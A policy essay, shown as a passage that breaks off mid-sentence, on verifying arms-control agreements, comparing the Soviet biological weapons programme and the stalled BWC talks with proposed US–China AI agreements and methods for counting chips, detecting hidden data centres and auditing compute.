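In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the British observer Richard Guthrie, shows that the aim has become modest. Everyone accepts that the 2027 review conference should create another working group, on compliance and verification, but in February 2026 the delegates were arguing about what that group would be allowed to discuss.

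Part of the dispute was over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Some delegations think verification requires binding rules, while others would add voluntary ones. The United States wanted the new group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require countries to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which contains the promise to share peaceful technology. In their view, a country that refuses to sell laboratory equipment may also be breaking the treaty.

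By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, up from 75 per cent in February, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreed text included the whole section on confidence-building measures and almost all of the passage on what the new verification group might discuss. The talks are further from success than this figure suggests, because no part counts unless the members adopt the whole. On the first day of the session, several delegations refused to confirm wording that had been agreed in informal talks. NTI lists controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology among the issues that remained deeply contested.

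Guthrie reports that the great majority of delegations supported the general direction, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also held up several passages. When it joined Iran in asking for more time to consider one proposal, the Brazilian chairman said, "These meetings are funny because we can have agreement between USA and Iran". The group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Measures that miss the 2027 conference may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

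### The proposal for an AI verification system

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Guthrie's daily reports on the two 2026 sessions describe American positions on many subjects but mention no proposal for such a system.

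AI could help governments study the declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention submit each year. These are written in several languages, and few governments have the staff to study them all. An AI system could translate them and compare them with scientific papers, patents, job advertisements, customs records and satellite images. It could flag a country that imports far more growth medium than its hospitals and factories need, or an institute that employs many microbiologists but has stopped publishing. UNSCOM's analysts did similar work by hand for Iraq, and AI could do it continuously for all 189 members.

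The software would still depend on what states let outsiders see. Soviet censors decided which papers appeared, and Biopreparat's plants made real products that could explain their purchases. A government with similar software could also revise a false declaration until the software found nothing odd. No analysis of records can reveal the purpose of a plant that makes vaccine today and has secret orders to make weapons in wartime.

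False alarms would be another problem, because secret weapons sites are rare. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and plants, and ten of them do illegal work. Even if the system flagged 90 per cent of the guilty sites and only 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would flag nine guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones, so a flagged site would have roughly an 8 per cent chance of being guilty. These numbers are invented, but any rare offence gives a similar result.

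It would also be hard to build a system that "everyone can trust". If the United States supplied the software, Russia and China would suspect that it produced the results Washington wanted. If the system relied on secret American intelligence, other members could not check its conclusions. An open system that used only public data would be easier to accept, but it would have less information.

A list of about 109 suspicious sites would still be very useful to a body that could visit them. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty used to visit more than twice that many industrial plants a year. The BWC has a support unit of four people and no inspectors, and in August 2026 the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding".

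## The Soviet case in the debate over US–China AI talks, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had published no limit on what either country may build, and no way for either to check on the other. People debating whether the two governments should go further often cite the Cold War as evidence. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports some of their arguments much better than others.

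### Where the talks stand

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, but their officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place that September in New York, as part of trade negotiations. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it, the Chinese state broadcaster reported (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*).

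During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that there was no formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

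Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military understanding. Neither side has explained how such an understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

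The incident channel is almost as vague. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments had planned the next round of the dialogue for November, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account makes clear whether the Shenzhen meeting was that round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

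Unofficial talks have continued alongside these. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, has made or advised on grants for several of them, including $100,000 for an AI dialogue organised by the Brookings Institution in Washington and €115,000 for a session on the risks of AI in biology.

### Contact as prevention

In its report on Track II dialogue, Founders Pledge uses Biopreparat as an example of how mistrust worsens an arms race. Soviet leaders apparently took Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons for a trick and expanded their own programme in response. Founders Pledge suggests that experts might have prevented this if they had met more often and exchanged information that showed the Americans' defensive intent.

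Its evidence is a passage by Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat deputy director who defected. He recalled the Soviet view that even if spies found no concrete evidence of American offensive work, "there could be no doubt that such work continued". The passage weakens the case for more contact. If officials stay certain of a secret programme when their own spies can find no trace of it, a visiting biologist who also finds none is unlikely to change their minds.

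The dates also count against the argument. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion by the end of 1971. By then scientists from both sides had been discussing biological weapons at Pugwash for twelve years, and the two academies had been exchanging visitors for just as long. Hardly any of the Soviet scientists who went to such meetings had a say in the decision. Yuri Ovchinnikov did, but his Western contacts seem only to have given him arguments for the weapons.

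An American biologist who told Soviet colleagues in 1970 that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme would have been right. But a double agent run by the FBI and the US Army was telling Soviet intelligence that the programme was continuing, and intelligence officers tend to trust secrets they think they have stolen over public assurances. The biologist could not have warned her colleagues about the deception, because most of the US government did not know about it.

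False fears may not have been the main cause of the programme. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology and General Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, and an exchange of visits would not have achieved either.

The best evidence for the Founders Pledge view is Alibek's tour of former American weapons sites in December 1991, which changed his mind about the United States. But he was persuaded by derelict machinery rather than conversation, and by then funding cuts had nearly stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet health minister's 1972 visit might have mattered more, but it did not satisfy him.

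Founders Pledge has a stronger case about how the programme kept going. Many of the programme's scientists believed they were defending their country against American weapons, and better information might have made them work less willingly or defect sooner. But they could not have closed the programme, and the KGB decided which of them could meet foreigners.

### A rival that means to cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. American law would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, they say, so rules that slowed everyone down would help it catch up. They would rather deny China chips, cloud computing and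 know-how, and have the United States move as fast as it can.

The paper's historical examples are Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's "extremely poor track record" on arms control, especially nuclear arms control. The main text never mentions the biological programme, which would have been a stronger example because the Soviet Union violated the BWC for about 17 years, starting the day it came into force.

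Soviet violations differed, however, in how easy they were to detect. A radar station at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but it was enormous, and American satellites found it in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The biological programme survived because no one could tell from above what its buildings were for. Both cases show that a government may sign a treaty and break it, and the biological case also shows how long it can get away with this when the evidence is hard to see. Violations of an AI agreement might resemble either case, depending on what the agreement limits.

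The United States lost surprisingly little from Soviet cheating on the biological weapons treaty. It had given up its own biological weapons before the treaty existed, thought them of little use, and still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Undetected cheating on a promise to hold back on AI could do the honest side much more harm, because both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military power. On this point, Dodge and Hochberg have reason to fear a greater danger than the Soviet precedent suggests.

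Their argument is weakest where they infer Chinese intentions from Soviet conduct. For China itself, they rely mainly on its record of avoiding obligations in trade agreements. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an American AI model against about thirty targets. The trade record is relevant, although a government may treat tariffs and weapons differently. The espionage is evidence of hostility, but the Soviet Union was also hostile when the United States negotiated verifiable treaties with it.

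Their alternative is also somewhat at odds with their own argument. They say nobody can inspect or cap computing time, but their plan would require the United States to control chips already in circulation and computing power that Chinese customers rent through the cloud. They admit current enforcement is leaky. If Washington learned to track chips well enough to deny them to China, it would also have part of what it needs to check an agreement. They could fairly reply that export controls, unlike inspections, don't need Beijing's consent.

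James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the think tank CEPA before the 2026 summits, also thought AI agreements premature, but not because cheating is inevitable. He argued that governments reach agreements when they see the same danger, all want to act on it and few parties are involved. He doubted that China was willing to discuss the risks seriously. China has since agreed to a dialogue, which partly weakens that judgement, but two of his other points have held up better. He recalled that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He also argued that nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last.

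The BWC would have come close to passing Lewis's test in 1972. Both superpowers said that biological weapons were a danger, said they wanted a ban, and settled the final wording between themselves. But the Soviet leaders did not share the American view that the weapons were useless, and they hid this by signing. A government can pretend to share a fear, so leaders' statements at a summit about the danger are not enough to meet Lewis's first condition.

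### Verification from the start

Akash Wasil and colleagues made an early case for robust verification of AI agreements in their 2024 paper *Governing dual-use technologies*, which compared agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. The BWC is the obvious warning in any such comparison, because it had no inspectors and its largest violator, the Soviet Union, went unpunished.

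Later events give this view some support. The prospect of foreign inspectors prompted the Politburo to order its stocks removed, and UN inspectors exposed Iraq's false account. The BWC also shows the risk of signing first and adding checks later. Its members began negotiating over inspections in 1995 and have still not agreed on any.

It is less clear that a better treaty was available in 1972. The Soviet leadership had just approved a large secret programme and would presumably have refused to admit inspectors, leaving a choice between a treaty without inspections and no treaty. The treaty was still of some use, because in 1990 the British and American ambassadors could protest that the Soviet Union was violating it. Without it, they could have objected only to a lawful programme.

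A government that checks a site without access to the building can accuse an innocent party as well as miss a guilty one. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples taken nearby seemed to link it to weapons. He calls them biological weapons, but in 1998 the United States suspected chemical ones.

The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would be very hard to verify. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation, just as they struggle to tell what a flask of bacteria is for. The promise might still hold if neither government wants a machine to start a war. American officials reasoned this way about the BWC, but the Soviet General Staff valued biological weapons more than the Americans did. Before relying on an unverified promise about military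 AI, either government would want to know how useful the other's officers would find whatever it bans.

Some proposals for the next talks go further than anything Bessent has described. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the governments settle which incidents they must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if one fails to report. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

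Either proposal would probably produce declarations, and like the Soviet ones under the BWC, they would not reveal anything a government chose to leave out.

### What talks can supply without honest participants

Founders Pledge argues that dialogues can be informative even when participants are not honest. A listener can notice who attends, who defers to whom, and whose face changes when a proposal comes up.

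The academies' meetings offered some clues of this kind. The Soviet civilian scientists hardly knew Rayevsky, the military doctor in their own delegation. An attentive American could have concluded that they knew little about military biology and that their reassurances were worth little. Facial expressions are much worse evidence, because a person who passes on a false story may believe it, as one of the Sverdlovsk doctors probably did.

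Governments expect this kind of observation. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Founders Pledge quotes an official in talks on AI and biology who assumed that someone on the other side was there to collect information. He did not mind, because he wanted his message to reach Beijing and thought Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster.

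Agreeing on definitions does not depend much on honesty either. A dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing has worked on what terms such as "autonomy" mean, and Yuyuan Tantian argues that the governments cannot coordinate until they agree on what counts as a "major risk". A delegate who plans to cheat can still help write a clear definition, which makes the cheating harder to excuse. The BWC never settled the boundary between defensive and offensive work, and Soviet officials explained away suspicious equipment as defensive.

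Scientists can also draft methods of inspection. During nuclear test ban negotiations, Soviet participants disliked an American proposal to send inspectors to their territory. Pugwash scientists suggested using sealed "black box" instruments that would distinguish earthquakes from secret tests. Governments never used the boxes, but two senior American officials credited the idea with a breakthrough in deadlocked talks, according to Founders Pledge. Steinbruner's limits on stocks of microbes and Shelokov's list of documents to request before a visit were similar work. The drafter's motives matter little, because anyone can test a draft by looking for ways to cheat. For example, Rayevsky's objection to Steinbruner's limits was sound regardless of what his ministry was hiding.

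Contacts sometimes bring unplanned benefits years later. Olga Yampolskaya helped present the false account of Sverdlovsk in 1986, then joined Meselson's investigation after the Soviet Union collapsed. Contacts can also help people inside a secretive state. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that Soviet moderates relied on foreigners for basic figures on the balance between Soviet and American forces.

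Finally, a dialogue can give intelligence analysts precise claims to check. Even a false one would be more useful to them than a vague true statement. For example, if a Chinese delegate said that no company was building an unusually large AI system, analysts could compare this with what they knew about the supply of chips.

These benefits have a drawback, because safety work on AI is often dual use. Founders Pledge gives the example of training models on human feedback, which can make them safer but also makes them more useful to their owners. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants has the same problem in a milder form, since a developer can also use a good test for dangerous abilities to measure progress towards them.

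### Safeguards for organisers

Founders Pledge recognises that participants may lie. After Chinese delegates at one unofficial meeting gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, it warned that nobody could take such claims at face value. It suggests that organisers compare what they hear in several dialogues, that participants ask outright how they can know a claim is true, and that analysts check claims against other intelligence. It also suggests that organisers question their own participants soon after a meeting to catch attempts at disinformation.

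Comparing what people say in different dialogues helps only if the speakers are independent, and the doctors and officials who told the tainted meat story were not. An organiser today would want to know whether Chinese delegates at two meetings had attended the same briefing. According to Founders Pledge, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more candidly outside them, as a few Soviet scientists did in 1984. Founders Pledge therefore values repeated meetings in person, with good hotels, dinners and drinks. These may encourage people to speak more freely, but they don't protect anyone who reveals a state secret.

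Asking for proof is more useful, even when none is given. If the Americans had kept a running list of unmet requests in 1986, they would have seen how much of the Sverdlovsk story depended on the word of a few people.

The questioning afterwards works best if it includes a sceptic like General Einsel, who saw in 1988 that the Soviet doctors' figures were evidence against the meat story. There is some evidence that contact makes people less hostile. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 review that found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact with another group and prejudice against it, but doubts that this applies to relations between states. Less prejudice is welcome in negotiators, though it could also make them slower to ask a rude but necessary question.

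### How far the comparison reaches

Most known biological weapons programmes were small. South Africa's used a few front companies and Iraq's a handful of sites, whereas the Soviet programme may have employed 65,000 people. Arguments from the Soviet case therefore rest on the most extreme violation on record, one that most of the BWC's 189 members have probably never thought of copying. That is only mildly reassuring about China, because a great power can hide things that a small state cannot. But there are too few great powers to work out how often they cheat. The two superpowers settled the BWC's wording together, but the Soviet Union built more weapons while the United States gave up its own.

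Soviet conduct is also not evidence of what China intends. The Soviet decision resulted from backward biology, an ambitious chemist and a general whose directorate was in trouble. China has a different government and a strong AI industry, and its announced agreements with Washington set no limit on AI development that it could break. Evidence about China's intentions has to come from China's own conduct, such as its trade record and its bargaining over weapons thresholds. The incident channel could add to this evidence with little extra effort. If American officials learned of a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory some other way, they could check whether China had warned them through the channel, and Chinese officials could do the same for accidents at American laboratories.

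The technologies differ as well. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant at least make different products, but Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see in between. AI is harder to check than biology in that respect, but it may be easier in another, because the hardware that software runs on may leave detectable traces, as Founders Pledge notes.

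The Soviet case is more useful for working out how to check a government's assurances than for judging its motives, because an assurance from someone who doesn't know the facts is weak evidence in any country. The case also gives reason to be wary of Washington, since a Chinese official who knew about the false messages from the FBI and the US Army could reasonably ask how Beijing would find out if something similar happened during AI talks.

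## What an AI agreement could check and what only insiders would know

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can therefore check some things about AI that they could not check about Soviet biology. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it starts. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation, whatever the model was for.

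Such a rule would avoid the BWC's central difficulty, because inspectors would not need to establish anyone's intentions. But they would still have to find the chips and work out how their owners had used them.

The Soviet programme stayed hidden for several reasons, each with a rough counterpart in AI. The last column below draws on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

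| Soviet failure | AI counterpart | Main measures | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government left sites off its declarations | An undeclared data centre | Chip counts, satellite images, power data | Usable now for large sites |
| Weapons plants also made medicines | A data centre that serves customers and also trains a forbidden model | Records of how each chip was used | Mostly research |
| Hosts chose which sites to show | A tour of a harmless data centre | Inspections where the inspectors choose | Usable now, if governments agree |
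| Delegates knew nothing about the programme | Officials and engineers who have never heard of a secret project | Interviews with staff | Usable now, uncertain results |
| Scientists had nobody safe to tell | AI staff bound by secrecy | Protected reporting, intelligence | Usable now, uncertain results |

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a search for a few giant data centres could miss it. Chips are also easier to follow from the point of manufacture because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most AI developers use.) Three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and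 only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

A count would begin with each country's declaration of how many chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could quietly remove them. They would also use manufacturers' and customs records to work out how many chips the country ought to have:

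missing chips = (made + imported) − (exported + scrapped + found at declared sites)

UN inspectors did the same calculation for Iraq's growth medium. It should work better for chips, which are expensive, carry serial numbers and, unlike bacteria, can't reproduce.

The records would contain errors, though. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case from February 2025, when Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. China also has its own chip makers, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as foreign sales records.

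Future chips could help confirm their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This would save many visits, but anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

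### Searching for undeclared data centres

Governments can look for hidden data centres without permission. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also lists electricity data, customs records and large payments to chip suppliers. A sudden rise in a region's chip imports, far beyond what its declared data centres need, would be a reason to ask questions. Governments already use most of these methods to follow arms exports, nuclear sites and financial crime.

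They work best on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites drawing at least about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives about 30 megawatts for 20,000 chips. These figures suggest 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so a training cluster of 100,000 chips would draw 100 to 150 megawatts.

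The research group Epoch AI has counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. Suppose China declared all but a small percentage of these.

| Share left out | Chips | Power if all at one site | Power per site if split among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,200 | 11–17 MW | 1.1–1.7 MW |
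| 5% | 56,000 | 56–84 MW | 5.6–8.4 MW |
| 10% | 112,000 | 112–168 MW | 11–17 MW |

A count that was 99 per cent complete would still miss 11,200 chips. If they were all at one site, they would draw just enough power for satellites to find them reliably. Even a hidden stock five times as large would draw too little power at each site to be found reliably if it were split across ten sites.

Hiding even 1 per cent of the chips could matter. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, 11,200 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations to train. Leading models have grown since then, so a model trained on the hidden chips probably could not overtake them through computing power alone, but it could be well beyond any model that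 existed in 2023.

Random visits could find some of the smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that fewer than 1,000 places in the United States could absorb a group of 2,000 chips, which draws 3.3 megawatts, without a conspicuous rise in their power use, but about 235,000 could absorb a group of 16. If a developer split a secret training run among 130 of these smaller places, the paper estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance after n visits is about 1 − (1 − 130/235,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at around 5,400 visits, so the estimate seems to allow for a search of about two years. An inspectorate of that size would be large for one country but conceivable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out 2,975 missions in 2022.

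Biological weapons are harder to search for than large computing clusters. A dangerous culture fits in a freezer, and a laboratory growing anthrax need not use noticeably more electricity than one growing yeast. A state can also regrow a stock it has destroyed, while a state that gives up its chips has to obtain new ones from a handful of factories. Daley places large computing clusters between biology and missile silos, which are easy to see and have only one use. A cluster is also easy to see, but from outside it looks the same whether its owner is running a chatbot or training an AI model for use as a weapon.

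### Working out what the chips were doing

Biopreparat's plants made real medicines, and a data centre can likewise serve paying customers while some of its chips train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for compute, meaning chips and the processing time they provide. The operator keeps a register of every job. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that lawful jobs used 14 million of them, the remaining 400,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million.

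Confirming the register is the hard part. In one method, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick an interval at random, repeat the training calculations from the copy at its start and check whether the result matches the copy at its end. They would have to do this on computers that both governments trusted, since the copies are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

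Baker and colleagues describe several other checks. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and power meters could show whether the chips had done more work than the register implied. The chips could also produce protected records of their activity. Inspectors might then use cryptography to confirm a statement about a job, such as its size, without seeing the model or its data.

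Very little of this would yet work against a government that wanted to cheat. Some AI chips already have useful security features, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems with the chip records, the cable devices and the power meters. Such a government might tamper with the hardware or disguise the computing jobs it runs. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. In August 2026 Daley still called it conjecture that inspectors could confirm a hostile state's compliance without learning its other secrets.

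A cruder method would limit what the hardware can do. For example, inspectors could allow chips to exchange data quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly between groups. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, given physical access to the chips. The biological equivalent would be to ban a laboratory from owning any vessel larger than a litre. Compliance with that ban would be much harder to dispute than compliance with a promise to use a large fermenter only for vaccines.

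Inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Records of chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments, or how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis. Pfizer had a similar worry about its secrets in 1994. Daley expects a cycle in AI, in which a government that fears spying hands over less data, making its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. Better software for analysing the data would help both inspectors and spies.

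### Choosing where to look

Physical inspection needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart note that access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Inspectors who may enter a data centre at any time, count the chips and talk to the staff do not need a perfect electronic record. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). An AI agreement could do the same at the largest data centres.

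Resident inspectors would watch declared sites, which a cheating government would presumably keep free of violations. They would also need the right to visit sites the host had not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request such a visit at short notice, and the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. A government that requests a visit has to reveal which site it suspects, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

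Governments would also have to bargain over the number of visits. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed inspections. AI talks could easily produce a similar compromise that covers only the giant data centres.

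### Asking the people who work there

Most of the Soviet academics who met Lederberg's group probably knew nothing about the weapons, and participants in AI talks could be just as ignorant. A diplomat may never have heard of a military project, and a company's safety researcher may not know what another team is training. Scher suggests, among many other measures, that companies regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. If managers told only the people working on a forbidden project about it, all five could sign in good faith.

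Interviews would be more useful if the inspectors chose whom to question, as inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty may. But at Vector, inspectors who questioned staff at random would have needed about 100 interviews for an even chance of meeting one person with clearance for offensive work, and that person would still have had to tell the truth. Scher suggests that the employee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. But few engineers would reveal a state secret in front of an official from their own government, and the Soviet scientists never did so at the academies' meetings.

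People who don't know a project's purpose could be more useful to AI inspectors than they were in the Soviet case, if governments write the rules well. Junior Soviet scientists could describe their experiments but often did not know that the work served a weapons programme, so they had no violation to report. If running an undeclared data centre is itself illegal, the technician who repairs its cooling system can expose the violation just by giving the address. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people worth interviewing.

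Lie detectors would add little for now. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

### Protecting those who report

Wasil and colleagues, like Scher, take the American financial regulator as a model for encouraging insiders to come forward. It pays people who report fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Those who report can stay anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation.

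The whistleblower model suits a company that is cheating its own government better than a government that is cheating on a treaty. A banker who reports fraud is helping her own country's authorities, but a Chinese or American engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military data centre could go to prison. Scher therefore suggests guaranteeing asylum for whistleblowers and their families. That removes one reason to stay silent, but the whistleblower still has to leave the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, whose defection gave Western governments their list of Soviet sites, asked for asylum only once he was in Paris.

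According to the commentary on the draft treaty, whistleblowers are likely to come forward, because governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. This seems too hopeful. Many Soviet scientists objected to the weapons on grounds of conscience, yet nobody of Pasechnik's rank defected until 1989. An AI agreement would do better to set out for staff in advance exactly what is illegal, whom to contact and what protection they would get, which the BWC never did for Soviet biologists.

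Baker and colleagues regard reporting programmes as ready to use, but say their effect depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are. The number of people involved could soon fall. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research, and he expects AI systems to do a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project that relied mainly on AI agents would employ very few people who could defect. Scher adds that governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people, and with fewer legal objections, but they could only monitor systems they knew about.

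Intelligence agencies would keep looking in any case. Nuclear treaties since the early 1970s have forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other technical means of monitoring, and an AI agreement could include the same rule. Agencies can also follow payments, intercept messages and recruit informants. Scher thinks secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have much physical presence. The agencies' evidence would also be as hard to publish as the evidence against the Soviet Union was.

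### What a count of chips leaves out

Developing better algorithms, the methods by which developers train models, takes little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For about half of those innovations, the original researchers had used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight such chips draw perhaps 12 kilowatts and would fit in an office, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Researchers need far more chips to test whether an idea still works in a large model, and many ideas fail at that stage. A secret group could therefore make progress for some time but would become easier to detect as it approached the frontier.

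A finished model is a file of numbers called weights, which its owner can copy without moving any chips. Daley warns that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model are too late to prevent it. Under the BWC a state could at least destroy its weapons in front of witnesses, but deleting a model in front of witnesses would not prove that the state had kept no copy. Scher and Thiergart recommend strong security to keep weights inside closely monitored data centres, but that protects better against theft than against an owner who wants to hide a copy.

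Developers also keep some models for internal use, and outsiders know about them mainly from company disclosures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

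METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has already had unusual access to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This was a voluntary review by evaluators in the same country. Chinese inspectors at an American company, or American inspectors at a Chinese one, could expect to see much less.

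Even a full record of a model's calculations would not show what its owner intended, because the owner can use the same system to find software flaws and then either repair them or attack through them. Dodge and Hochberg argue that inspectors cannot check computing time, weights, talent or electricity. They are mostly right about weights and talent but too pessimistic about chips and electricity, at least for the largest training runs.

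### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Governments would limit computation because they can measure it, but they fear a model's ability. A fixed limit restricts ability less over time, as developers learn to train equally able models with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computation when the limit was set.

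Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller clusters. Under the same assumption, a dangerous model that takes 20,000 chips today would take 2,500 in three years. The power drawn would fall from about 30 megawatts to about 4, well below what satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail. New chips could still go only to monitored sites, where inspectors could watch them, so an early and accurate count would keep much of its value.

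Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that a limit could age very quickly. They give the perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how well each one predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower number is better. For a text of N pieces,

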